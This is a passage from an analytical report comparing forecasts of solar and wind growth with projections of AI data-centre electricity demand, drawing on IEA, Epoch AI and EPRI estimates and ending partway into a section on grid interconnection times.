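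The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* covers the 60 largest electricity markets. Growth was fastest in small countries, reaching 2.6% a year for wind in Ireland and 1.8% for solar in Chile. Large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar. Countries that started later did not grow faster, even though solar panels had become much cheaper by then. The researchers suggest that the less favourable social, economic and political conditions that delayed these countries also slowed their growth once they had started.

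World solar output has since grown faster than these limits would suggest. Its annual increase equalled about 1.6% of the world's electricity supply in 2024 and 2% in 2025, when the world's solar growth by this measure was faster than Chile's at its peak. Half of the climate scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C had called for global solar growth above 1.4% of electricity supply a year, a rate that Cherp and colleagues had considered hard to reach.

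Such peaks can mislead because growth in many countries comes in pulses, according to Jakhmola and colleagues, who include three of the 2021 study's researchers. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, growth in wind or solar slowed after an apparent peak and then reached a higher one, often after a change of policy. An S-curve fitted after the earlier peak makes the temporary slowdown look like saturation.

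Their own model, PROLONG, allows for pulses. The researchers simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, then trained a machine-learning program on them to predict worldwide growth from incomplete national records. When they gave the model data only up to 2015, its median forecast of solar's share in 2023 was 4.8%, close to the actual 5.3%.

| Share of world electricity in PROLONG | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
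|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 2030 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Solar, 2040 | 9.7% | 19.6% | 35.4% |
| Onshore wind, 2030 | 11.5% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| Onshore wind, 2040 | 15.1% | 22.8% | 33.6% |

Solar already supplied about 9% in 2025, so the low end of PROLONG's range for 2030 would require its share to fall. The median may be low as well. In its mid-year update, the IEA expects solar generation to rise by about 600 TWh this year and by a similar amount in 2027. That would bring solar's share to 11–12%, close to PROLONG's median for 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on lists of planned projects are usually more accurate than theirs over periods shorter than five years.

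The 2021 limits remain useful as a warning about individual countries. By 2021, no large country had added solar worth 2% of its electricity supply every year for a decade, and much of the world's recent growth took place in China.

### How fast panels could power their own factories

Factories need energy to make panels, which puts a limit on how fast solar could grow using only its own output. The energy payback time, T, is the number of years that a solar plant takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. Suppose that a solar fleet has a nameplate capacity of C, and that each gigawatt generates E terawatt-hours a year. Making one new gigawatt then takes T × E. If the owners spend a share f of the fleet's output on making panels, they can add

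f × C × E ÷ (T × E) = f × C ÷ T

gigawatts a year. Dividing by C gives the highest possible growth rate:

growth rate = f ÷ T

It is reasonable to assume that modern silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, less in sunny places and more in cloudy ones. A solar industry that relied on its own energy and used half its output to make panels could then grow its capacity by 50% a year, doubling it every 1.4 years.

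Delays lower the limit. If a plant starts generating d years after the factory uses the energy to make it, the growth rate g satisfies g = (f ÷ T) × e^(−g × d). With half the output reinvested and T equal to one year, a one-year delay cuts growth from 50% to 35% a year, and doubling takes two years. Adding batteries lengthens T, because making them also takes energy.

The energy payback limit isn't holding solar back now. With a payback time of one year, making the 698 GW of panels installed in 2025 took about 730 TWh, or 26% of that year's solar output and a little over 2% of the world's electricity. Factories can also use energy from sources other than solar. With 10% of the world's electricity, they could make almost 3,000 GW of panels a year, more than four times the amount installed in 2025. The payback limit would matter only if solar capacity had to double in a year or less, or if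 other users of electricity refused to give any up.

### The argument that AI could speed up solar construction

Some people who expect AI to transform industry argue that solar could grow much faster than it ever has. They reason that panels soon generate as much energy as it took to make them, that factories can mass-produce panels and robots, that AI and robots could replace the workers whose numbers limit construction, and that the raw materials are plentiful. Robots could then build solar plants to power more factories, which would make more robots.

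The energy part of the argument holds up, but a solar plant takes much longer to repay its cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the average investment cost of solar across countries in 2022 at $985 per kilowatt, and average yearly output at 1.2 MWh per kilowatt. At an electricity price of $50 per MWh, a kilowatt earns $60 a year, so it takes about 16 years to repay its cost before maintenance, even if it repays the energy used to build it in one year. Wages, returns to investors, land and materials account for most of that gap. If AI and robots removed most of the labour cost at every step from the mine to the building site, plants could repay their cost much sooner, and owners could finance faster growth from their own sales.

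But robots would first have to be built in large numbers, which also takes factories, metals and energy. The whole system, including robots and factories, has a longer payback time than a panel alone. Robots would also start from a small base, so even rapid doubling might add little to total construction for several years.

More factories would not help much either, since existing ones are partly idle. In 2023 a panel cost about $260 per kilowatt, while the rest of a solar plant, including installation and permits, cost $300–900 per kilowatt. Free panels would therefore cut the investment cost by 22% to 46%. Larger savings have to come from the building site. Every site is different, but site costs have fallen as fast as panel costs, so there is no sign yet that they are hard to reduce.

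Materials are a harder problem. Way and colleagues find that mineral prices have stayed roughly constant for more than a century, because better technology has only offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. Solar plants need silver, copper, aluminium and glass, and a new mine takes years to open. Better AI might find and develop deposits faster, but the record suggests that a sudden rise in demand would first raise prices.

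Land is scarce only in some places. At roughly 2 hectares per megawatt, 5 GW of panels cover about 100 square kilometres. Deserts have plenty of room, but neighbours can object and power lines may be far away. Jakhmola and colleagues attribute the eventual slowdown in solar and wind growth to local opposition, conflicts over land, political backlash and grid problems. Kratzenberg (2021), in *A short review and discussion about the limiting factors*, identified ten such limits and argued that exponential growth could continue if governments and companies dealt with them. AI could prepare permit applications faster, but officials, courts and landowners would still decide on them.

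For a forecast to 2035, the argument is therefore strongest at sites where one owner controls a large area of sunny land, has permission to build, and needs no new grid connection. Elsewhere, faster manufacturing would not remove the main delays.

### How past forecasts have done

Most official projections have underestimated solar. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine research teams of how fast the investment cost of solar would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. The teams meant the projections to explore what might happen under different policies, not to serve as forecasts, but governments and climate researchers used them to plan.

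Capacity projections had the same problem. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how long solar and wind equipment lasts, finds that successive IEA scenarios underestimated solar's growth. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their results with about 570 scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) database, and several of these had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

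One cause is that many of these scenarios assume governments will keep their current policies, whereas governments kept strengthening their support for solar. Way and colleagues also found that modellers limited how cheap solar could get and how fast it could grow. Models need such limits, because a learning curve without them can make a model install panels at an impossible speed. But the modellers set them too tight, and actual costs fell below the supposed minimum several times.

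Simple extrapolation has erred in the other direction, overestimating growth. *One hundred percent renewable energy generation in 2030* (2021) extended the exponential trend and found that solar alone could in theory meet the world's electricity demand in 2027, though it described a mix of wind, solar and hydropower as more probable. By 2025, solar supplied about 9% of the world's electricity.

The error in a forecast of solar additions after 2019 would have depended on the choice of growth model. Additions had hardly grown for two years, so a forecaster might have assumed that they would stay at 114 GW a year. That would have given 684 GW for 2020–2025, less than a third of the 2,326 GW that IEA PVPS counted. Assuming 30% annual growth would have given about 1,890 GW, which is still too low, but by only 19%.

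The 2026 fall in solar additions could mean that the old pattern is over. Forecasters expected this fall, unlike the surge of 2023. In October 2025 the IEA forecast that solar additions would reach almost 600 GW that year and then drop to a little over 500 GW in 2026, TaiyangNews reported. The IEA later counted 605 GW for 2025, close to its forecast. Its forecast for all renewables in 2025 was a little over 750 GW, below the total of about 800 GW given in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

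One year of falling construction is not enough to show which curve solar is following, and what it means depends on the cause. The IEA mainly blames China's move from fixed tariffs to auctions, which could be a one-time shock, after which growth resumes. Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026) reports that Francesco La Camera, who heads IRENA, puts more weight on power grids that cannot carry the new output. In the first half of 2026, China rejected enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year. Grid limits of that kind get worse as solar grows, so they would slow its growth as in an S-curve.

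There is evidence for both explanations. Chinese developers rushed to beat the tariff deadline, which made the following year look weak. But in Spain, wholesale prices were negative for 244 hours in 2024, 494 in 2025 and 700 in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). The IEA attributes this to rapid solar growth and limited transmission capacity to France. Worldwide, advanced-stage renewable and storage projects waiting for a grid connection grew 60% in a year to 3,000 GW, WAM reported.

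### Current forecasts

The IEA's *Renewables 2026*, published in November, forecasts that the world will add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, 57% more than in the previous six years. Solar makes up about 3,600 GW of this, with 2,000 GW from large plants and about 1,500 GW from smaller systems, such as those on roofs (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

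This forecast amounts to nearly constant construction. Solar additions would average 600 GW a year, the same as the IEA counted in 2025. Total renewable additions would be 733 GW in 2026 and then average about 810 GW a year from 2027 to 2031, about the same as in 2025. Additions would still be much higher than in the previous six years because the industry was much smaller when that period began.

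SolarPower Europe is more optimistic. It expects solar additions to fall by 8% in 2026, to about 610 GW, and then to grow by about 9% a year, according to Solarserver's *Globaler Photovoltaik-Ausbau im Jahr 2025 bei 664 Gigawatt* (2026). pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) covers GlobalData's longer-term forecast, and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives the IEA's forecast for 2035.

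| Forecast | Solar additions | Total solar capacity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, October 2025 | 3,600 GW in 2025–2030, nearly 700 GW in 2030 | – |
| IEA, long-term outlook of 2025 | about 540 GW a year by 2035 | – |
| GlobalData, 2025 | about 560 GW a year in 2031–2035 | 4,800 GW in 2030, 7,600 GW in 2035 |
| SolarPower Europe, June 2026 | 864 GW in 2030 | 6,600 GW in 2030 (high case 7,600 GW) |
| IEA, November 2026 | 3,600 GW in 2026–2031 | – |

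GlobalData's total for 2030 is far below SolarPower Europe's, partly because the firms start from different counts. None of these forecasters expects near-exponential growth. SolarPower Europe's forecast of 6,600 GW in 2030 is almost the same as the 6,500 GW that constant additions would give, and even its high case is close to the logistic curve with a ceiling of 15,000 GW. If builders added 600 GW of solar a year, the panels added over ten years would generate an average of about 720 GW at a capacity factor of 12%.

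These forecasts include less wind than solar. The IEA's total leaves about 1,200 GW for all renewables other than solar, including hydropower, so wind additions can average at most 200 GW a year, compared with about 160 GW in 2025. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* cut its 2025 forecast for American wind growth, onshore and offshore combined, by almost 60%, or 57 GW.

The IEA's revisions show how much these forecasts depend on policy. In October 2025 it cut its forecast for renewable growth to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW. It expected 129 GW less solar in China and 140 GW less in the United States than a year earlier, but raised its forecasts for India by almost 10% and for the Middle East and North Africa by 23%. Since the fuel shock of 2026, the IEA has expected emerging economies other than China to add as much renewable capacity as advanced economies for the first time. It also expects China's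 share of additions to fall from over 60% in 2025 to an average of 53%.

The largest reversal was in the United States. The IEA cut its forecast of American solar growth by almost 40% in 2025, then raised it by 45% in 2026 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *US Renewable Energy Market to Add 314 GW by 2031*). That leaves the forecast at roughly 87% of its 2024 level, although the period it covers has moved forward by a year. The IEA cites demand from data centres as a major reason for the increase, along with delays in the supply of gas turbines and the many financed projects hurrying to qualify for tax credits. It expects the United States to add about 280 GW of solar from 2026 to 2031, or 47 GW a year, with construction strongest in the next few years and slower once the tax credits end.

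## Forecasts of AI's electricity use set against solar and wind growth

Forecasts of AI's electricity use differ far more than forecasts of solar capacity. For 2030, SolarPower Europe's high case for solar is about 60% above GlobalData's forecast. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to draw 53 GW on average that year, but if computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate, they would need more than thirty times as much. Even AI's current electricity use is uncertain, because nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in use. Analysts either count the chips manufacturers have sold or look for the buildings that house them.

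### Counting chips

Epoch AI derives its figure of about 30 GW at the end of 2025 from chip sales. Its researchers add up the chips that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold each quarter since 2022, and apply a simple formula:

power capacity = chips sold × rated power per chip × 2.5

The chips alone account for about 12 GW. The multiplier for all other equipment applies to a data centre full of one recent type of Nvidia server, so it would differ for older or less efficient buildings.

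Companies rarely disclose exact chip sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. The database does not subtract retired chips, but these are few compared with recent sales.

The 30 GW is the power all these chips would need if they ran at their rated maximum at once, but some were not running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If installation takes one quarter, chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating by then, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Older chips use more power for the same computing, so leaving out the newest chips reduces power by less than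 it reduces computing. Operating capacity at the end of 2025 was therefore at least 24 GW with a one-quarter delay and at least 18 GW with a two-quarter delay.

### Counting buildings

Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of individual sites from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to *AI data centers*. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information on more than 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of the total. Site records include locations and construction dates, which sales data lack, but they miss smaller sites and AI chips inside ordinary data centres.

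The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite. Their "inferred potential capacity" grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, Asianet Newsable reported from the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The sites would reach about 50 GW when finished. These figures are estimates of how much power the buildings could draw, not metered use.

The IEA's 17 GW is below Epoch AI's 30 GW, even though it describes a date nine months later, but the IEA counts only selected large sites, while Epoch AI counts almost every AI chip sold. If AI power capacity kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate derived below, chips sold by the end of June 2026 would need about 46 GW. If installation takes three months, those chips would all be operating in September, and the IEA's sites would hold about 37% of that capacity. Epoch AI's 86 sites hold 44%, but of computing rather than power, and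 their share of power is probably lower because the newest sites have the most efficient chips. The two lists may not contain the same sites, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that both counts can be right.

### Capacity and average use

Data centres use much less energy than their capacity suggests, and solar and wind only have to replace the energy used. The IEA puts the capacity of all data centres at 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. They used about 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, or 46% of that capacity. Operators often request a larger grid connection than they first need and fill the building with servers over time.

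| Estimate | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI chips sold, all at full power, with overheads | 30 GW |
| IEA, September 2026 | 93 large AI sites, potential capacity | 17 GW |
| IEA, same sites when finished | Planned capacity | 50 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | Capacity of data centres of all kinds | 120 GW |
| IEA, 2025 | Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh (18 average GW) |
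| IEA, 2025 | Electricity used by all data centres | 485 TWh (55 average GW) |

The IEA's estimate that AI used an average of 18 GW is somewhat higher than Epoch AI's chip count suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If chips became 40% more efficient, their power capacity rose from about 14 GW to 30 GW and averaged about 21 GW over the year. To use 18 GW, the fleet would have had to run at 84% of its rated power, or more if many chips were waiting for installation. That is above the 70–80% that Newkirk and colleagues report for training servers. The IEA's AI-focused data centres probably also contain older chips and ordinary servers that the sales data leave out.

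Estimates of past electricity use also differ for data centres as a whole. S&P Global puts their use in 2025 at 788 TWh, about 60% above the IEA's figure. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes, accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference. The rest probably arises because S&P Global starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

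### The IEA's forecast for 2030

Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, after growing 12% a year for five years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projection. In its central forecast, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their use will nearly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. AI-focused sites account for most of the projected increase, rising from 155 to 465 TWh.

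The *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 gives a slightly higher figure for 2030, 1,000 TWh, and attributes about 75% of the rise to AI-focused sites. The figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which, according to Carbon Brief, includes policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force. The IEA's solar scenarios of the same kind were too low for years.

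This forecast has barely changed since 2025, although investment has risen sharply. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise 75% in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes the steady forecast to bottlenecks in both chip production and power supply. Chip production is held back by memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. The bottlenecks in power supply are gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027.

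### EPRI's forecast and its starting point

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the American power industry, worked with Epoch AI on a higher forecast. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, about half of it in the United States. The researchers compared projections of chip production, companies' investment plans and industry specialists' assessments, and several methods gave growth of 60–70% a year.

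They started from 10 GW in 2025, a third of Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that year. Timing explains much of the gap. One of their sources was a count of about 6 GW for chips shipped up to mid-2024, which they extrapolated to about 9 GW. At the growth rate they used, a doubling every ten months, the total would reach 9 GW around the start of 2025 and about 21 GW by the end of the year.

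The difference in starting point greatly affects the forecast. Growth of 60–70% a year from 30 GW would lead to 315–425 GW at the end of 2030, while reaching 100 GW in 2030 would now require growth of only 27% a year. EPRI's total therefore looks low unless growth slows sharply, as the IEA expects.

EPRI also forecast the power that the largest single training runs will need. The method breaks power growth into its causes:

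power growth = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)

Computing per training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that each year hardware becomes 33–52% more efficient and runs become 10–20% longer, which spreads the same work over more days and so reduces the power needed. On these assumptions, power per run would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. Supplying 4 GW continuously would take about 17 GW (AC) of solar panels at the capacity factor of American solar plants. Developers added 27 GW of large solar plants in the United States in 2025.

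The upper end of the efficiency range depends on developers switching to less precise arithmetic, which allows chips to do more calculations per watt. EPRI points out that developers might instead use the savings to train larger models, in which case power demand would not fall.

### If demand follows the IEA's forecast

The IEA projects that data centres of all kinds will use 465 to 515 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, a rise of about 100 TWh a year. According to Ember, solar output rose by 636 TWh in 2025 alone, more than the projected five-year rise in data-centre use. The IEA expects solar output to rise by about 600 TWh (68 average GW) in 2026, about six times the average yearly rise in data-centre use.

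Other users also want that electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the IEA's forecast that world demand will rise by roughly 1,100 TWh a year, so data centres account for about 9% of the growth. Renewable output should rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, nearly enough to cover the growth in demand, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. DonanımHaber's *Güneş enerjisi kömürü 2034'te, doğal gazı 2035'te geride bırakacak* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to make up a fifth of demand growth to 2030. If total demand grew as the IEA expects, this would be about 220 TWh a year, twice the IEA's figure for data centres but still well below solar's yearly growth.

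The comparison is much less favourable in the United States, where EPRI expects AI capacity to rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. At 80% average use, 45 GW of new capacity would consume 36 GW on average. The IEA forecasts 47 GW (DC) of new American solar a year, which would supply about 42 GW on average after five years, so AI would use most of it. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. At the same rate of use, they would consume about 80 GW on average, nearly twice what the new solar plants would generate.

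Demand is also concentrated within countries. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grid can now support at its peak. The IEA adds that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

The favourable global result depends on the bottlenecks lasting. The IEA says demand could be higher after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded the supply of chips and power equipment.

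### If computing keeps growing at its recent rate

The trend in AI computing leads to very different figures. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI research that Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* relays. This is growth of 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)). Hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the power needed grows more slowly:

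3.3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.36 times a year

The table applies that rate to the end-of-2025 figure of 30 GW. The last two columns show the average use from each year's new capacity if chips and buildings run at 80% or 50% of capacity.

| End of year | AI capacity (GW) | Added in the year (GW) | Average use of the addition, at 80% (GW) | At 50% (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 71 | 41 | 33 | 20 |
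| 2027 | 167 | 96 | 77 | 48 |
| 2028 | 393 | 226 | 181 | 113 |

Solar's record yearly increase, in 2025, was equal to 73 average GW. On this path, the AI capacity added in 2027 alone would exceed that. If the new equipment ran at 80% of capacity, its energy use would also be slightly higher than solar's record increase. At 50%, the energy use of newly added equipment would not pass that level until 2028.

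The growth rate of computing affects the forecast more than the efficiency gain does. Epoch AI infers from companies' spending plans that the world's computing capacity will grow two- to threefold a year rather than 3.3-fold. With the same gain in efficiency, a doubling would add only 18 GW of AI capacity in 2027, and a tripling would add about 73 GW, equal to solar's record. If computing grows 3.3-fold, varying the efficiency gain across EPRI's range of 33–52% a year gives additions of 76 to 110 GW in 2027.

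The trend in AI capacity cannot last until 2030. It would lead to about 2,200 GW by then, which at 80% use would consume about 15,000 TWh a year, nearly half of the world's present electricity generation. The trend describes demand fairly well for one or two years, and it can be used to find out which supply would fall short first.

Growth at the leading AI companies is an even less reliable guide to the world total. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to have 5–6 GW each at the end of 2026. But the two companies used only about 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, and part of their growth comes from renting capacity that others would have used. In an example from Epoch AI, if two companies with a 20% share grew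 a third faster than the industry, they would hold about 80% of all AI computing within five years. After that they could grow no faster than chip production.

### Chips and money may run out first

The chips sold in 2025 needed about 16 GW of power. On the trend path, manufacturers would have to supply chips and servers that need 41 GW in 2026 and 96 GW in 2027, six times the 2025 figure. They would have to do this during a memory shortage that the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

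Money is a related limit. The IEA expects $4 trillion of investment in data centres and their equipment by 2030, and another 120 GW of capacity, or about $33 billion per GW. At that price, the trend path's 41 GW in 2026 would cost almost $1.4 trillion and its 96 GW in 2027 about $3.2 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that AI investment would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world economic output. AI capacity probably costs more than $33 billion per GW, because the IEA's total includes ordinary data centres with cheaper servers.

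Analysts disagree about how soon financing will slow construction. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay from their balance sheets, so the pace will depend on investors' expectations. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A fund that holds shares in AI infrastructure companies had lost over 43% of its value in 2026 by the time the IEA published its outlook in November. After studying Anthropic's construction plans, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

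Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, and Ostrovsky argues that a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Solar plants cost about $1 billion per GW in 2022, so the 8 GW of panels needed to produce an average of 1 GW would cost about $8 billion without batteries, roughly a quarter of the cost of 1 GW of data centre capacity. A shortage of solar plants would therefore come more from building time, permits or grid connections than from price.

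If chip supply and investment limit AI's electricity use to the IEA's projected path until 2030, solar and wind growth will not limit AI globally before then. If the chip shortage eases, AI's electricity use would again need to be compared with solar growth, at a larger scale.

### A terawatt of AI in ten years

One terawatt (1,000 GW) of continuous AI load would use 8,760 TWh a year, about 27% of the world's present electricity generation. To reach it in 2035, AI's electricity use would have to grow by 50% a year for a decade from the IEA's figure of 155 TWh. The IEA recorded 50% growth for AI-focused data centres in 2025, but it expects about 25% a year until 2030.

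In 2025, solar and wind together generated about 5,500 TWh. This combines Ember's 2,778 TWh for solar with an estimate of about 2,700 TWh for wind, which assumes that wind output grew as fast as in 2024. If existing users keep using all of this electricity, annual solar and wind output has to grow by the full amount of the new load within ten years.

The comparison also depends on how fast electricity demand grows in the rest of the economy. POWER's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces* gives the IEA's 2025 projection as nearly 1,000 TWh a year through 2035. The table assumes that solar and wind meet all new demand.

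| New load in 2035 | New output needed (TWh a year) | Average yearly rise (TWh) | Growth in solar and wind output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 1 TW continuous | 8,760 | 876 | 10% a year |
| Other users alone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11% a year |
| Both | 18,760 | 1,876 | 16% a year |
| Both, with AI averaging 0.5 TW | 14,380 | 1,438 | 14% a year |

Solar and wind output rose by about 850 TWh, or 18%, in 2025. AI alone would need ten years of growth at almost exactly that amount, leaving none of the added output for the rest of the world. Supplying both AI and the rest of the world would take an average yearly rise more than twice as large. The required growth of 16% a year is lower than the 2025 rate, but it becomes harder to sustain because the same percentage requires a larger increase each year. In the tenth year, output would have to rise by about 3,300 TWh, about four times the 2025 increase.

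In the last row, "a terawatt" means installed capacity. If the computers and buildings used half of that capacity on average, as data centres do today, AI would need 4,380 TWh a year.

Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that, in the IEA's scenario, solar output reaches 9,381 TWh in 2035 and wind output grows 2.3 times, to about 6,200 TWh on the estimate above. Their combined output grows 11% a year, about what the other users need. A terawatt of AI would require solar and wind to generate about 55% more in 2035 than in that scenario, not counting the data-centre demand it already includes.

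If gas, nuclear and hydropower met a quarter of the combined new demand, solar and wind would have to grow by 13.5% a year instead of 16%. AI could also change how much energy others use. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI might raise the world's total energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, while known uses of AI to save energy could cut final consumption by about 3%. These effects might roughly cancel out.

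Supplying 18,760 TWh a year takes an average output of 2,140 GW. If solar and wind each supplied half at the capacity factors of today's fleets, builders would have to install an average of about 890 GW of panels and 400 GW of wind turbines a year for ten years. Existing panel factories could make that many panels. Wind installations would have to rise to two and a half times their 2025 record.

These figures cover only annual energy. Running a terawatt of AI computing on solar power and batteries somewhere as sunny as Las Vegas would take about 17,000 GWh of batteries, by Ember's ratio of 17 GWh per GW. The world added 250 GWh in 2025. To reach 17,000 GWh in a decade, additions would have to grow by about a third every year, and all of them would have to go to AI. Additions grew by 46% in 2025, so such growth is possible, but grids are competing for the same batteries.

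### Is AI's demand overstated?

In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who have long studied computing's energy use, write that many recent assessments of AI's effects "lack rigor". They consider the electricity use of AI operations easier to analyse than AI's wider effects on the economy, but still deeply uncertain.

Lists of planned projects exaggerate demand because developers apply for more grid connections than they will use, and plans cost little to announce. This makes forecasts that add up those applications less reliable. It does not affect Epoch AI's chip count, which includes only delivered hardware, or the satellite records of buildings under construction.

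Efficiency is a stronger reason. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Kauf concludes that the projected growth depends on new and heavier uses, such as AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

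By a rough calculation, the forecasts imply much heavier use of AI. Our World in Data cites an IEA estimate of about 50 watt-hours for an agent's request that involves extended reasoning, compared with about 0.3 for a typical ChatGPT query. The 50 watt-hours covers only the chips, and overheads bring it to roughly 120. If the 465 TWh that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030 went entirely to such requests, they would handle about ten billion a day, more than one for every person on Earth. A terawatt of constant demand would correspond to about 200 billion a day. People would not type that many requests, so demand on this scale would have to come from software that works without supervision, and from training. If energy per request keeps falling, using the same amount of electricity would take even more requests.

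So far, use has grown faster than efficiency. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in about a year, according to the IEA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew attention in early 2025 for training models with around a tenth of the computing that comparable American models needed, which started a debate about whether developers would keep scaling up their computing. EPRI found little evidence that the benefits of more computing were leveling off. Ostrovsky explains that developers have used the savings to build larger models, which attract more customers.

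Our World in Data notes that some critics argue the IEA's forecast is too low. The IEA's projection for 2025 was accurate, but one year is a weak test of a forecast that depends on bottlenecks lasting until 2030. EPRI's 2025 forecast was well above the IEA's and assumed a fleet of 10 GW, but within five months Epoch AI estimated that chip sales had already reached three times that level.

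## How long plants and grid connections take to build

A data center developer with the chips and the money still has to wait for electricity. A new American solar plant typically starts selling power about five years after its owner requests a grid connection, although construction takes only one or two years. Time to power, the wait that matters for AI, runs from choosing a site to having electricity for its computers.

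### Five stages

Every project passes through the same stages. The developer secures land and permits, the grid operator studies the connection, factories make the equipment, crews build the plant, and engineers test it and switch it on. Stages can overlap, as when a developer orders a transformer while the grid operator is still working on its study. Adding up the columns below would therefore overstate the total time.

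| Typical range in months | Site and permits | Connection study | Slowest equipment | Construction | Switching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 3–24 | 23–40 | 29–33 (transformer) | 12–24 | 1–6 |
| Solar-plus-storage | 3–24 | 23–40, none if off-grid | 29–33 (transformer) | 12–24 | 2–6 |
| Onshore wind | 12–48 | 23–40 or more | 29–33 (transformer) | 12–36 | 1–6 |
| Offshore wind | 48–84 | during permitting | 12–24 (turbines) | 24–48 | 6–12 |
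| Transmission line | 36–120 | part of planning | up to 48 (transformers) | 24–48 | 1–3 |

The study and transformer columns come from American records and industry surveys. The upper ends of the construction ranges for solar and wind plants come from the inputs to a market simulation in *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025): two years for solar, three for onshore wind and four for offshore wind. These times cover only civil and electrical works. Baumgärtner and Farmer put solar planning at a few months and find that wind developers usually buy turbines one to two years before a plant opens. The other ranges are rough estimates.

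Two projects known for their delays show how long slow cases can take. Vineyard Wind 1, off Massachusetts, got its lease in 2015 and began construction in 2021, and the EIA still counted it among the plants due in 2026. Developers first proposed in 2006 the SunZia power line, which runs about 880 km from New Mexico to Arizona, and construction began in 2023.

### What the interconnection records measure

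The best evidence on finished plants is *Queued Up*, an annual study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The edition with data to the end of 2024 (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) covers the interconnection queues of seven regional grid operators and 49 other grid areas, which together hold about 97% of American generating capacity. It measures the months from each finished plant's connection request to commercial operation, then takes the median for the plants that opened each year.

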